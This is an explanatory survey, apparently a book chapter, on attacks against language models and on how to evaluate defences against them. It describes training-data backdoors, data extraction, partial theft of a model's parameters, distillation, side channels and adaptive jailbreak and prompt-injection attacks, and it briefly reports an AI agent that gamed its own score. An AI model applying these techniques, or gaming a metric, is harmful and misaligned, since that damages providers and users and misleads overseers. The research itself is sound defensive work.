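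The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text, as developers normally do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random. Each contained the opening of an ordinary document, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

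The researchers tested for a backdoor by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no visible difference to the attack. One likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the dilution.

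Souly and colleagues also trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. They then poisoned the refusal training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, which learned to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

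Getting 250 documents into a training set looks feasible. Carlini and colleagues had shown that an outsider could replace training images by buying expired web domains, and had estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Filters might still remove the documents, especially ones full of random tokens. A backdoor also works only if the trigger reaches the model. Attackers who want a forbidden answer can type the trigger themselves, but to harm other users they would have to get it into those users' conversations, perhaps by prompt injection.

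The larger uncertainty is whether the backdoor would survive the full training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The team didn't put its poisoned models through that training, and it says it has not demonstrated a complete attack. When the researchers continued to train the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, which the team chose because it is easy to measure early in training. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough to make an agent leak files in one particular situation, or whether the number stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

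The poisoner is also at a disadvantage compared with someone who writes a malicious email, because the poisoner has to plant the documents before training begins. The provider can then inspect the data and the finished model for as long as it likes before release.

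## Attackers who want the data, the model or free use of it

Some attackers poison a model by adding text to its training data. Others try to extract training text from the model, which is possible because models memorise some of it. Attackers may also want to copy the model, see what other people discuss with it, or use it at someone else's expense.

### Memorised training data

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to make each next token of the training text more probable. The model picks up only general patterns from most text. But if a passage appears many times, or the developer trains the model on the same data repeatedly, the passage can become so probable that the model will reproduce it word for word. Researchers say the model has memorised such a passage, and they call retrieving it extraction. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models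 memorize?*, estimated that GPT-type models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could store about 675 megabytes.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted over 10,000 different memorised passages from ChatGPT for $200 in fees. The passages included paragraphs from novels, program code and people's contact details, and the longest ran to more than 4,000 characters. The researchers had first tried a method that worked on open models, but only 0.02% of the tokens ChatGPT produced belonged to long passages copied from the web, which made it seem to have memorised almost nothing. They succeeded with a certain repetitive request that made the model stop behaving like a chatbot and produce text resembling random web pages, some of it memorised. Of the 15,000 outputs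 they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised.

OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the team needed another way to tell memorised text from invented text. They combined four public collections of web text into nine terabytes and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They chose that length by looking for overlaps between existing collections and news articles written later. Apart from quotations, none was longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled the figure to be safe. The check missed a lot of memorised text. When they searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150, while the collections contained only 70. They thought they might extract about a gigabyte of training data with a bigger budget, but that estimate assumes that ChatGPT's memorisation follows the same curve as a small open model's.

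The usual test for memorisation would have missed the problem. When the team gave ChatGPT the beginnings of passages it had already disclosed, it completed only 3.5% of them correctly, while a less conversational OpenAI model completed 75%. Chat training had hidden the memorised text without removing it, and it took an attack to show this. The attack was still poorly suited to spying on a particular person, because the attacker couldn't choose whose details came out.

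OpenAI began to block requests containing that kind of repetition. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood, security engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox, reported in *Bye Bye Bye* (2024) that a slightly different kind got past the filter and extracted memorised text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI widened the filter within five days. But filtering requests doesn't remove the memorised text from the model, so another method may still extract it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that recovered thousands of passages by undoing a model's chat training.

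### Whole books and false alarms

More recent work has recovered much longer texts. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They extracted 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, nearly word for word and without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but complied after 258 automatically generated variations of the request and produced 95.8% of the book. GPT-4.1 complied only after 5,179 variations and stopped at the end of the first chapter, having produced 4.0% of the book.

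Harry Potter is an extreme case. The team tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. Companies have since replaced all four models. People can read Harry Potter without a jailbreak, so the main danger is legal and falls on the provider. Courts are considering whether such output infringes copyright and how easily people can obtain it.

Shorter matches are harder to interpret because a good model can guess the end of a sentence it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare training text with similar text that the model cannot have seen. They tested whether OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, could complete Wikipedia passages with the exact next ten tokens. The model did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data and 1.84% of the others, so about a quarter of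 the apparent memorisation was probably good guessing.

They turn this comparison into a test for single passages. The researcher scores a suspect passage by how probable the model finds it, then scores *N* similar passages that the model has never seen. If *c* of these score at least as high as the suspect, then

p = (1 + c) / (N + 1).

If a suspected passage ranks above all 99 unseen passages, it gets p = 0.01. Researchers who claim memorisation only at that level will do so wrongly for at most 1% of passages the model has never seen, provided the comparison passages are similar to the suspected one.

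The test can also detect memorised text that no attacker could extract. For some books, Llama 3.1 70B gave comparable unseen passages such low probabilities that a passage with a probability only slightly above 10⁻²⁷ would count as memorised, though nobody could make enough requests to see it appear. A model may therefore have memorised far more than an attacker can obtain.

The distinction matters in court. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that commercial models, after some extra training, could reproduce up to 85–90% of certain books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts any five-word match, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt. Researchers normally require about 37 words. The requests also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, which could give away some of the wording. Cooper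 accepts that the longest matches, of several hundred words, are real extraction, but went public because people preparing lawsuits wanted to cite the 85–90% figure. The objection seems sound, because without a comparison on books the models had never seen, nobody can tell how much of that figure is memory.

### Part of the model itself

Providers keep their models' parameters secret, but a model's answers can reveal some of them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models by sending them ordinary requests.

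Before a model chooses a token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix **W** to get one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. If g(p) is the hidden vector for a prompt p, the scores are

z = W · g(p).

The hidden vector has *h* entries and the list of scores has *l*, which is much larger. Some Llama models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 4,096 entries.

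A toy model might have four output words and a hidden size of two. Each word's score is the first entry of the hidden vector times the first number in the word's row of **W**, plus the second entry times the second number.

| Word | Row of W | Prompt 1, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt 2, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt 3, hidden vector (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| no | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
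| maybe | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| never | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The attacker sees only the scores. The third list is exactly twice the first minus the second. Every later list will also be a combination of the first two, because every hidden vector with two entries is a combination of (3, 1) and (1, 2). Four freely chosen numbers would almost never fit this pattern, so the attacker concludes that the hidden size is two.

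For a real model, the attacker collects *n* lists of scores as the columns of a matrix **Q**. Then **Q** = **W** · **H**, where the columns of **H** are the unknown hidden vectors. The rank of **Q**, the number of independent directions in which its columns vary, can't exceed *h* and reaches *h* with enough varied prompts. Rounding errors add small variations in other directions, so the attacker uses a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, to measure how much the lists vary in each direction. The variation falls sharply after about the *h*-th direction. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the method estimated 2,047.

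The same lists nearly reveal **W**. In the toy case, the attacker can use the first two lists of scores as the columns of a substitute matrix. The substitute equals **W** · **G**, where **G** is an unknown two-by-two matrix made of the two hidden vectors. It can produce every score that **W** can, so the attacker can't tell from the scores alone which is the original.

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers used this feature to bring other tokens into the top five, a few at a time. A log-probability is the token's score minus an amount that is the same for every token in that reply, so subtracting one log-probability from another cancels that amount. After correcting for the boost they had added, they could piece together the whole list of scores.

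| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed the sizes. Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer only from ada and babbage, and deleted it afterwards. They had no way to extract the earlier layers, which involve more than a single multiplication, so a thief could not have run a copy of the model. They saw no immediate practical use for the extracted layer, though the hidden size gives some idea of how large the whole model is.

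OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The team's suggested remedies included forbidding requests that use both features at once, since the attack costs about ten times as much without the combination. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's size without any scores, from how many facts the model knows. The estimate relies on findings that models store roughly two to four bits of knowledge per parameter. A provider can hardly block this method, because it needs only the model's answers to questions.

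### Copying by imitation

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without learning any of its parameters. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many requests and trains a weaker model to answer similarly. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

In February 2026 two American companies accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September Anthropic alleged a much larger case, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic disrupts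 Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

| Company accused by Anthropic | Exchanges with Claude | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, from May to July | September 2026 |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers who ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for a single account to pass as a busy customer. The requests stood out only when thousands of similar ones arrived from accounts with matching timing or shared payment methods. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training a model to reason.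 When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In September Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their customers' live conversations to Claude and kept the replies as training data. Some of the conversations contained sensitive information. Two days earlier, three US security agencies had named six Chinese companies, including all four in the table, in a joint warning. MeriTalk reports that the agencies put the total at billions of tokens since late 2024.

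DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations. The Chinese embassy called a White House memo on the subject "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September China's commerce ministry said that the accusations had no basis and that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

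Anthropic gives specific figures for how much the companies asked, but not for how much their models improved as a result. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it supports US limits on chip exports to China and presents the campaigns as a further reason for them.

Whether imitation is an attack or only a breach of terms depends on how the imitator gets the answers. Claude answers each request as it should, but Anthropic's control over who may use it fails. Getting round a ban with false identities is an attack on that control, and Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* adds that, according to Anthropic, such operations can also involve stolen payment cards and login details. A customer who pays under their own name and then trains a rival model on the answers may break a contract, but hasn't attacked anything. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities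 over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes another route, buying logs of other people's conversations, which requires no contact with the provider.

Critics also point out that American companies trained their own models on other people's writing without permission. This makes it harder for those companies to argue that learning from someone else's output is theft in itself, though it doesn't excuse fraudulent accounts.

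### Conversations and system prompts

Some attackers send the chatbot nothing and only watch other people's traffic. Chatbots encrypt their conversations, but most send each answer in small pieces as the model produces it, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the pieces. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or trained a classifier to recognise a conversation's topic from these patterns. Their test topic was the legality of money laundering, according to Security Affairs' *AI chat privacy at risk*.

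The researchers tested 28 models. For many, the classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations it finds with its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. McDonald and Bar Or also report high precision when there were 10,000 other conversations for every one on the topic. Precision matters in mass surveillance because, at that ratio, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of other conversations would raise about 100 false alarms for every conversation on the topic.

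The classifier recognises only topics that the attacker has trained it on, and it can't recover the text of a conversation. A government could still use it to find out who was asking about a banned subject. Providers can disguise the pattern by padding the pieces with extra data or sending several tokens together. Microsoft and OpenAI introduced fixes, but some other companies had not when TechNadu published *LLM Side-Channel Attack ‘Whisper Leak’ Exposes Encrypted Communications*.

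System prompts are easier to steal because the model may repeat them. But the loss is mostly commercial, since a competitor can copy the operator's instructions.

### Stolen access

Developers who use a model through its programming interface identify themselves with a key, a string of characters that works like a password, so anyone who obtains it can use the model in the owner's name. According to Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation*, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected customers' publicly exposed login details and used them to enter AI services, including Microsoft's. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the group altered the services, resold access and gave buyers instructions for making forbidden material, including sexual images of celebrities.

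Information Security Buzz describes three tiers in the group: people who built the tools, people who distributed them, and people who made the images. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and later named four, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Stolen accounts also make bans less effective, because the attacker loses only a key and the customer who owned it may lose the service.

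An attacker can waste a provider's computing power without stealing a key. In tests for Dropbox, Breitenbach and Wood found short requests that kept a GPT-4 model writing until the connection timed out after ten minutes. Many such requests at once could slow the service for everybody. OpenAI added a time limit of its own but did not confirm the finding as a bug.

### Confidentiality, integrity, availability and misuse

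NIST's taxonomy lists four attacker goals. One is misuse, and the other three match the traditional classes of computer security, which are confidentiality (NIST calls it "privacy"), integrity and availability.

| What the attacker wants | Class |
|---|---|
| Forbidden help, such as malware | Misuse |
| A company's files, through its assistant | Confidentiality |
| A false refund, a better score for a CV, or an embarrassed operator | Integrity |
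| A backdoor planted through poisoned training data | Integrity |
| Memorised training data, a hidden prompt or the model's parameters | Confidentiality |
| The topic of someone else's conversation | Confidentiality |
| A slow or unavailable service | Availability |
| A rival model trained on the answers | Fits badly |
| Use of the model at someone else's expense | Fits badly |

Imitation is hard to categorize because no single answer is secret or forbidden. It could count as a breach of confidentiality if the model's abilities are a trade secret, but the provider sells those abilities to anyone who pays. Misuse fits better, because the provider restricts what customers may do with the answers. A safety classifier that judges one answer at a time would still have nothing to block.

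Stealing an access key breaches confidentiality, and in the Storm-2139 case it led to misuse. But a thief who uses the key only for ordinary programming makes no forbidden requests, and the model works normally. The owner still has to pay for the thief's use, a harm that none of the four classes covers.

Prompt injection fits more than one class. An attack like EchoLeak is meant to steal secret files, but it works by making the assistant follow a stranger's instructions, which is a failure of integrity. The table sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, so it lists EchoLeak under confidentiality.

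## Testing a defence against attackers who adapt to it

Researchers and companies have proposed defences against most of these attacks, and they usually support a new defence with a test in which few attacks get through. Such a test means little unless the attacks were designed to beat that defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker learns how the defence works, thinks about what it would miss, and keeps changing the attack until it gets through. A fixed list of attacks is not adaptive, because the attacks on the list don't change and were usually written before the defence existed, to beat some other system.

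For example, suppose a spam filter adds 3 points for the word "prize" and 2 for "click", subtracts 1 each for "meeting", "minutes" and "agenda", and blocks any email that scores 3 or more. An email containing "prize" and "click" scores 5, and the filter may well catch all of last year's spam. But a spammer who knows or guesses the scores can add the other three words at the bottom, which lowers the score to 2. The email then gets through, and the reader understands the offer as well as before.

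### From spam filters to doctored pictures

Dalvi and colleagues described attacks of this kind in 2004, as did Lowd and Meek soon afterwards. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2017 history of the field, counts these as the first work in adversarial machine learning. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues divided attacks into those on a system's training and those on the finished system. They also questioned whether machine learning was suitable at all where somebody wants it to fail.

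In 2005, spammers began to put their text into pictures. Developers built filters that could read text in pictures, so spammers added random noise to the pictures. Biggio and Roli call this a reactive arms race, in which each side learns only from the other's last move. They want designers to work out the attacker's next move and try it on their own system before release.

In 2013 two groups showed that tiny changes to a picture could fool neural networks. Hundreds of papers proposed defences, and a few researchers began to check whether they worked.

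### Three rounds of broken defences

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner attacked ten methods for spotting doctored pictures. One method took a network that reads handwritten digits and trained it to give an eleventh answer, "doctored", besides the digits 0 to 9. It caught 98.5% of doctored pictures when the attacker didn't know about the eleventh answer. Carlini and Wagner then set the same attack program to look for pictures that the network would read as a wrong digit instead of answering "doctored". The program succeeded every time, and the changes to the pictures were only about 10% larger on average. The detector had learned to recognise only one kind of doctored picture, so the attacker could make other kinds that it missed.

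All ten methods failed against an attacker who knew about them. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Image attacks normally follow the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless, for instance by rounding the pixel values first. After rounding, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero, but larger changes can still affect the network's output. The researchers sent each picture through the rounding as usual and calculated the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. Where a defence changed pictures at random, they averaged the gradient over many random changes.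 Six of the seven defences failed completely and one failed partly. These defences had stopped the standard attack from finding doctored pictures that fooled the network, but such pictures still existed.

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless used only known techniques to break thirteen more, at least in part. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had given the attack program a goal that could be fully met without fooling the classifier. The team's attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

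One defence that held up in 2018 was adversarial training, in which the developer keeps generating new attacks against the network during training and teaches it to classify them correctly. A network trained this way still classified 47% of pictures correctly under Athalye and colleagues' attacks. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still works but is harder to use on larger models, makes them less accurate on ordinary pictures, and doesn't protect against kinds of change that the training left out.

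### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers who moved from image models to language models mostly went back to fixed tests, according to Nasr and colleagues. They reused lists of old jailbreaks and injections, or ran a standard attack program without adapting it. Nasr's team, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took twelve published defences and adapted their attacks to each one. The paper came out in October 2025 and later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference.

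The defences were of four kinds:

- **Prompting** adds instructions for the model, for example by repeating the user's request after any outside text.
- **Training** shows the model many attacks and teaches it to ignore or refuse them.
- **Filters** are separate classifiers that look for jailbreaks or injected instructions.
- **Secret checks** rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON, for instance, runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same actions anyway, outside text must have caused them.

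All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each came to working, and uses the best to propose the next ones. The team ran this loop with gradients, reinforcement learning, a search using language models, and people, choosing for each defence the methods they thought most likely to work. In the search, one language model rewrites the texts and another rates the results from 1 to 10. The ratings help an attacker who sees only the target model's answers tell which attempt came closest. Most of the attacks needed no access to the target model's internals, though the search did see the filters' verdicts and confidence scores.

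MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, but the search succeeded against it 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning beat two other trained defences, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, in every case. The lesson from pictures seems to apply here too, since all three models were trained on weak attacks or on attacks prepared in advance.

The team tested most of the prompt injection defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work and software checks whether the agent followed a planted instruction. The table gives results for two underlying models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

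| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) | Fixed attack (Gemini) | Adaptive search (Gemini) | Adaptive search (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompting) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompting) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
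| MELON (secret check) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

PIGuard was the most resistant filter, at 71%, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did with no defence. Some of its resistance may come simply from blocking a lot of text. Many of the successful injections are hard to filter because, like the EchoLeak email, they read like routine office messages.

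The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. Anyone who used it to test a defence on that model would have recorded a perfect score even if the defence did nothing. Against the adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini with no defence held up about as well as Gemini with PIGuard, which suggests that the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of defence. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger attack budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well.

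Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that attackers know a defence's design, and that knowledge helped against MELON. On a Llama model, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without being told how it worked. Given a description, the search found instructions that took effect only in the real run, and it succeeded 95% of the time.

The team left out defences such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because a planted instruction can't add a step to a finished plan and the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. Such systems can do fewer kinds of task. *AutoDojo* (2026), an adaptive benchmark that is cheaper to run, did include defences that restrict the system around the model. Five of the ten defences it tested kept the success rate of a fixed attack near zero on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. The adaptive attack got through four of those five, including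 PIGuard, where the success rate rose from zero with the fixed attack to 28.0% with the adaptive one. It did not get through the fifth, Progent, which restricts the system around the model.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in agents before Nasr and colleagues did. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they bypassed eight defences, and their attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each.

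### People, software and repeated attempts

Nasr's team also held an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 people took part. Contestants wrote text for an agent to come across in its work, watched what the agent did, and tried again. Nobody told them which defence was in place, or whether there was one. They beat every challenge, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios where the team could compare the two.

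The comparison somewhat favours the humans because it counts all the contestants as a single attacker who succeeds if any of them does, while the search had one run at each scenario. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A company that hires one good tester should therefore not expect to find everything a crowd would.

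Variety helps automated attackers too. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark, set three leading language models to attack one another in 21 scenarios. Together, the three attackers found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone.

The same benchmark measures what happens when an attacker can respond to refusals. Attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3–19.0% within 15 rounds, depending on the defending model. Part of that rise may come from having more tries rather than from adapting. An attack with a 1% chance per try would succeed about 14% of the time in 15 independent tries, so a fairer comparison would also give 15 tries to an attacker who doesn't adapt. Even so, a benchmark that stops after the first attempt would miss nearly all of these successes.

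An average can also hide a serious weakness. Attackers had similar overall success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they beat Opus 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7% of the time. The number of trials was small, so the true figure for Opus could be anywhere from 36% to 80%, but even 36% is far above its average.

### AI systems as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needed its own attack. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) by giving AI agents the code of 75 image defences and asking for programs that break them. An agent succeeded if it at least halved the defence's accuracy. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the 24 defences from a teaching course, which had tidy code, but only 37% of the 51 from real research projects.

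Messy code was a large part of the difficulty. In an early version of the study, from March 2025, Carlini and colleagues recorded where their best single agent got stuck on the 51 real defences. It failed to get 20 of them running in a usable form, and couldn't obtain gradients from another 9. It completed attacks on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated programming library. Each attempt cost less than $4. Agents have become much better at programming since then, so these results probably understate what current ones could do.

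*Claudini* (2026) uses AI agents to invent attack methods. An agent such as Claude Code receives the code of more than 30 published attack algorithms, writes a new one, tests it, and repeats this about a hundred times. One target was an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best existing algorithm fooled it 47.5% of the time and the best new one 80%. Against the largest version of MetaSecAlign, the new algorithms succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best existing one. The agents had developed these algorithms by trying to make other models output random tokens.

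Most of the new algorithms recombined old ideas, and the agents did much worse without the collection of published algorithms. After one agent ran out of real improvements, it began to game its score, for example by trying many random starting points. The score improved, but the attack did no better on new targets. The algorithms need the target model's weights, so an outsider can't run them directly against a closed chatbot.

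Tramèr and colleagues seem to have underestimated how far attacks could be automated. But people still decided what the algorithms in *Claudini* should aim for, and choosing the wrong aim was one of the main faults that Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020. The attack on MetaSecAlign also had an easy aim, which was to make the model print a particular word. *Claudini* proposes automated attacks of this sort as the minimum that any new defence should survive. That seems reasonable because they need little human labour, as long as nobody takes survival as proof that the defence is secure.

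### Whether an unlimited budget breaks everything

Most of the defences that Nasr's team broke did not take unlimited time or computing power to break. On Gemini, when the search succeeded, it typically needed between 14 and 46 queries, depending on the defence. The developers of these defences therefore can't dismiss the results by objecting that anything fails against an attacker with unlimited resources and that real attackers don't have them.

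It carries more weight for systems that are harder to break, where the useful question is how much an attack costs. FAR.AI's dollar figures for universal jailbreaks are one answer. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose counting the arithmetic operations that an attack uses, because this doesn't depend on the hardware or on anyone's prices. Running a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about

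C ≈ 2NL

operations. A 250-token answer from a model with 8 billion parameters thus takes about 4 trillion. The team adds up the operations at each step of an attack and plots them against the share of harmful requests that have succeeded so far. One number they take from this curve is the average cost per request at which half the requests have succeeded.

They applied this to Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The compute figures below are in trillions of operations, and each attack had at most ten steps.

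| Stage of training | Stock disguises | Rewriting by another model | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 9 | 11 | 59 |
| After learning from sample answers | 52 | Not reached | Not reached |
| After learning from preferences | 41 | 80 | 521 |
| After reinforcement learning | 26 | 72 | 504 |

The model was hardest to break after the first stage of chat training, and the later stages made it easier to break again. A developer who tested only the final version would not have noticed this weakening. The effort needed to break a single model also differed by up to about five times between kinds of harm.

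The amount of computation these attacks need shouldn't reassure anyone. A full run of the gradient search on 200 requests took three to ten hours on a single processor, or about one to three minutes per request. A result of "not reached" means only that ten steps weren't enough, and people normally run this kind of search for hundreds.

Measuring an attack by the number of computing operations it takes can also make large models look safer than they are. Breaking a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters by gradient search took 20 times as many operations as breaking one with 0.5 billion. Most of that difference comes from the model's size, because the larger model has 14 times as many parameters and each step of the search therefore takes about 14 times as many operations. When a model is closed, the provider runs those operations and the attacker pays only for the queries.

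A more serious limitation is that all three attacks were standard, and nobody adapted them to the models. The cheapest attack that testers know gives only an upper limit on what an attacker has to spend, because a better attack may cost less. Cost is a good way to report the results of adaptive testing, but a cost figure based on weak attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is, just as a low success rate based on them does.

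### Why language models are harder to test

Researchers took years to learn how to test defences for image models, and that was an easier problem than testing defences for chatbots. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two problems and warns that another decade of research may bring no meaningful progress.

In the image problem, the attacker could change each pixel by up to a small fixed amount, and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong answer. But an attacker can send a chatbot anything, and harmful text has no formal definition, so nobody can say precisely which attacks a defence has to withstand.

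Searching for attacks is also harder, because gradients work much less well on text than on pictures. People still often find the best attacks, so a developer who tests a defence only with an automated program may miss attacks that a patient person would find in an afternoon.

Testers then have to judge thousands of answers, and usually leave this to another language model. These judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless, and an attack that fools the chatbot may also fool the judge. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a developer uses the same judge as a filter in the defence. The filter removes every answer that the judge would classify as harmful, so the defence gets a perfect score no matter how many harmful answers the judge misses.

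Companies also change closed models without notice, so if an attack stops working, outsiders often can't tell whether the company made the model more robust or just blocked that one attack.

These difficulties are greatest for jailbreaks, because software can usually check whether an attack on an agent worked. These checks aren't fully reliable, though, and Nasr's team needed human referees for some disputed attempts in the contest.

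### What a credible evaluation must contain

An evaluation should begin with a falsifiable claim that states the threat model and what counts as a successful attack. Testers who know how the defence works then attack all of it, using several methods and including human attackers. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to give human testers the details of every defence in the system, and advise academics to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand before publishing it. Testers should continue until more effort produces no new successes, and report how much effort that took.

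They also need to check that their attacks are any good. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs for image defences. An attacker who may make larger changes to an image should succeed more often, and one who may change it without limit should always succeed. An attacker who can see inside the model should do at least as well as one who can't. If the results break these rules, the attack is faulty and its low success rate isn't evidence that the defence works. For chatbots, a similar check is to run the attacks on the undefended model first. If they fail there too, as the fixed attack did on GPT-5 Mini, the test can't show whether the defence has any effect.

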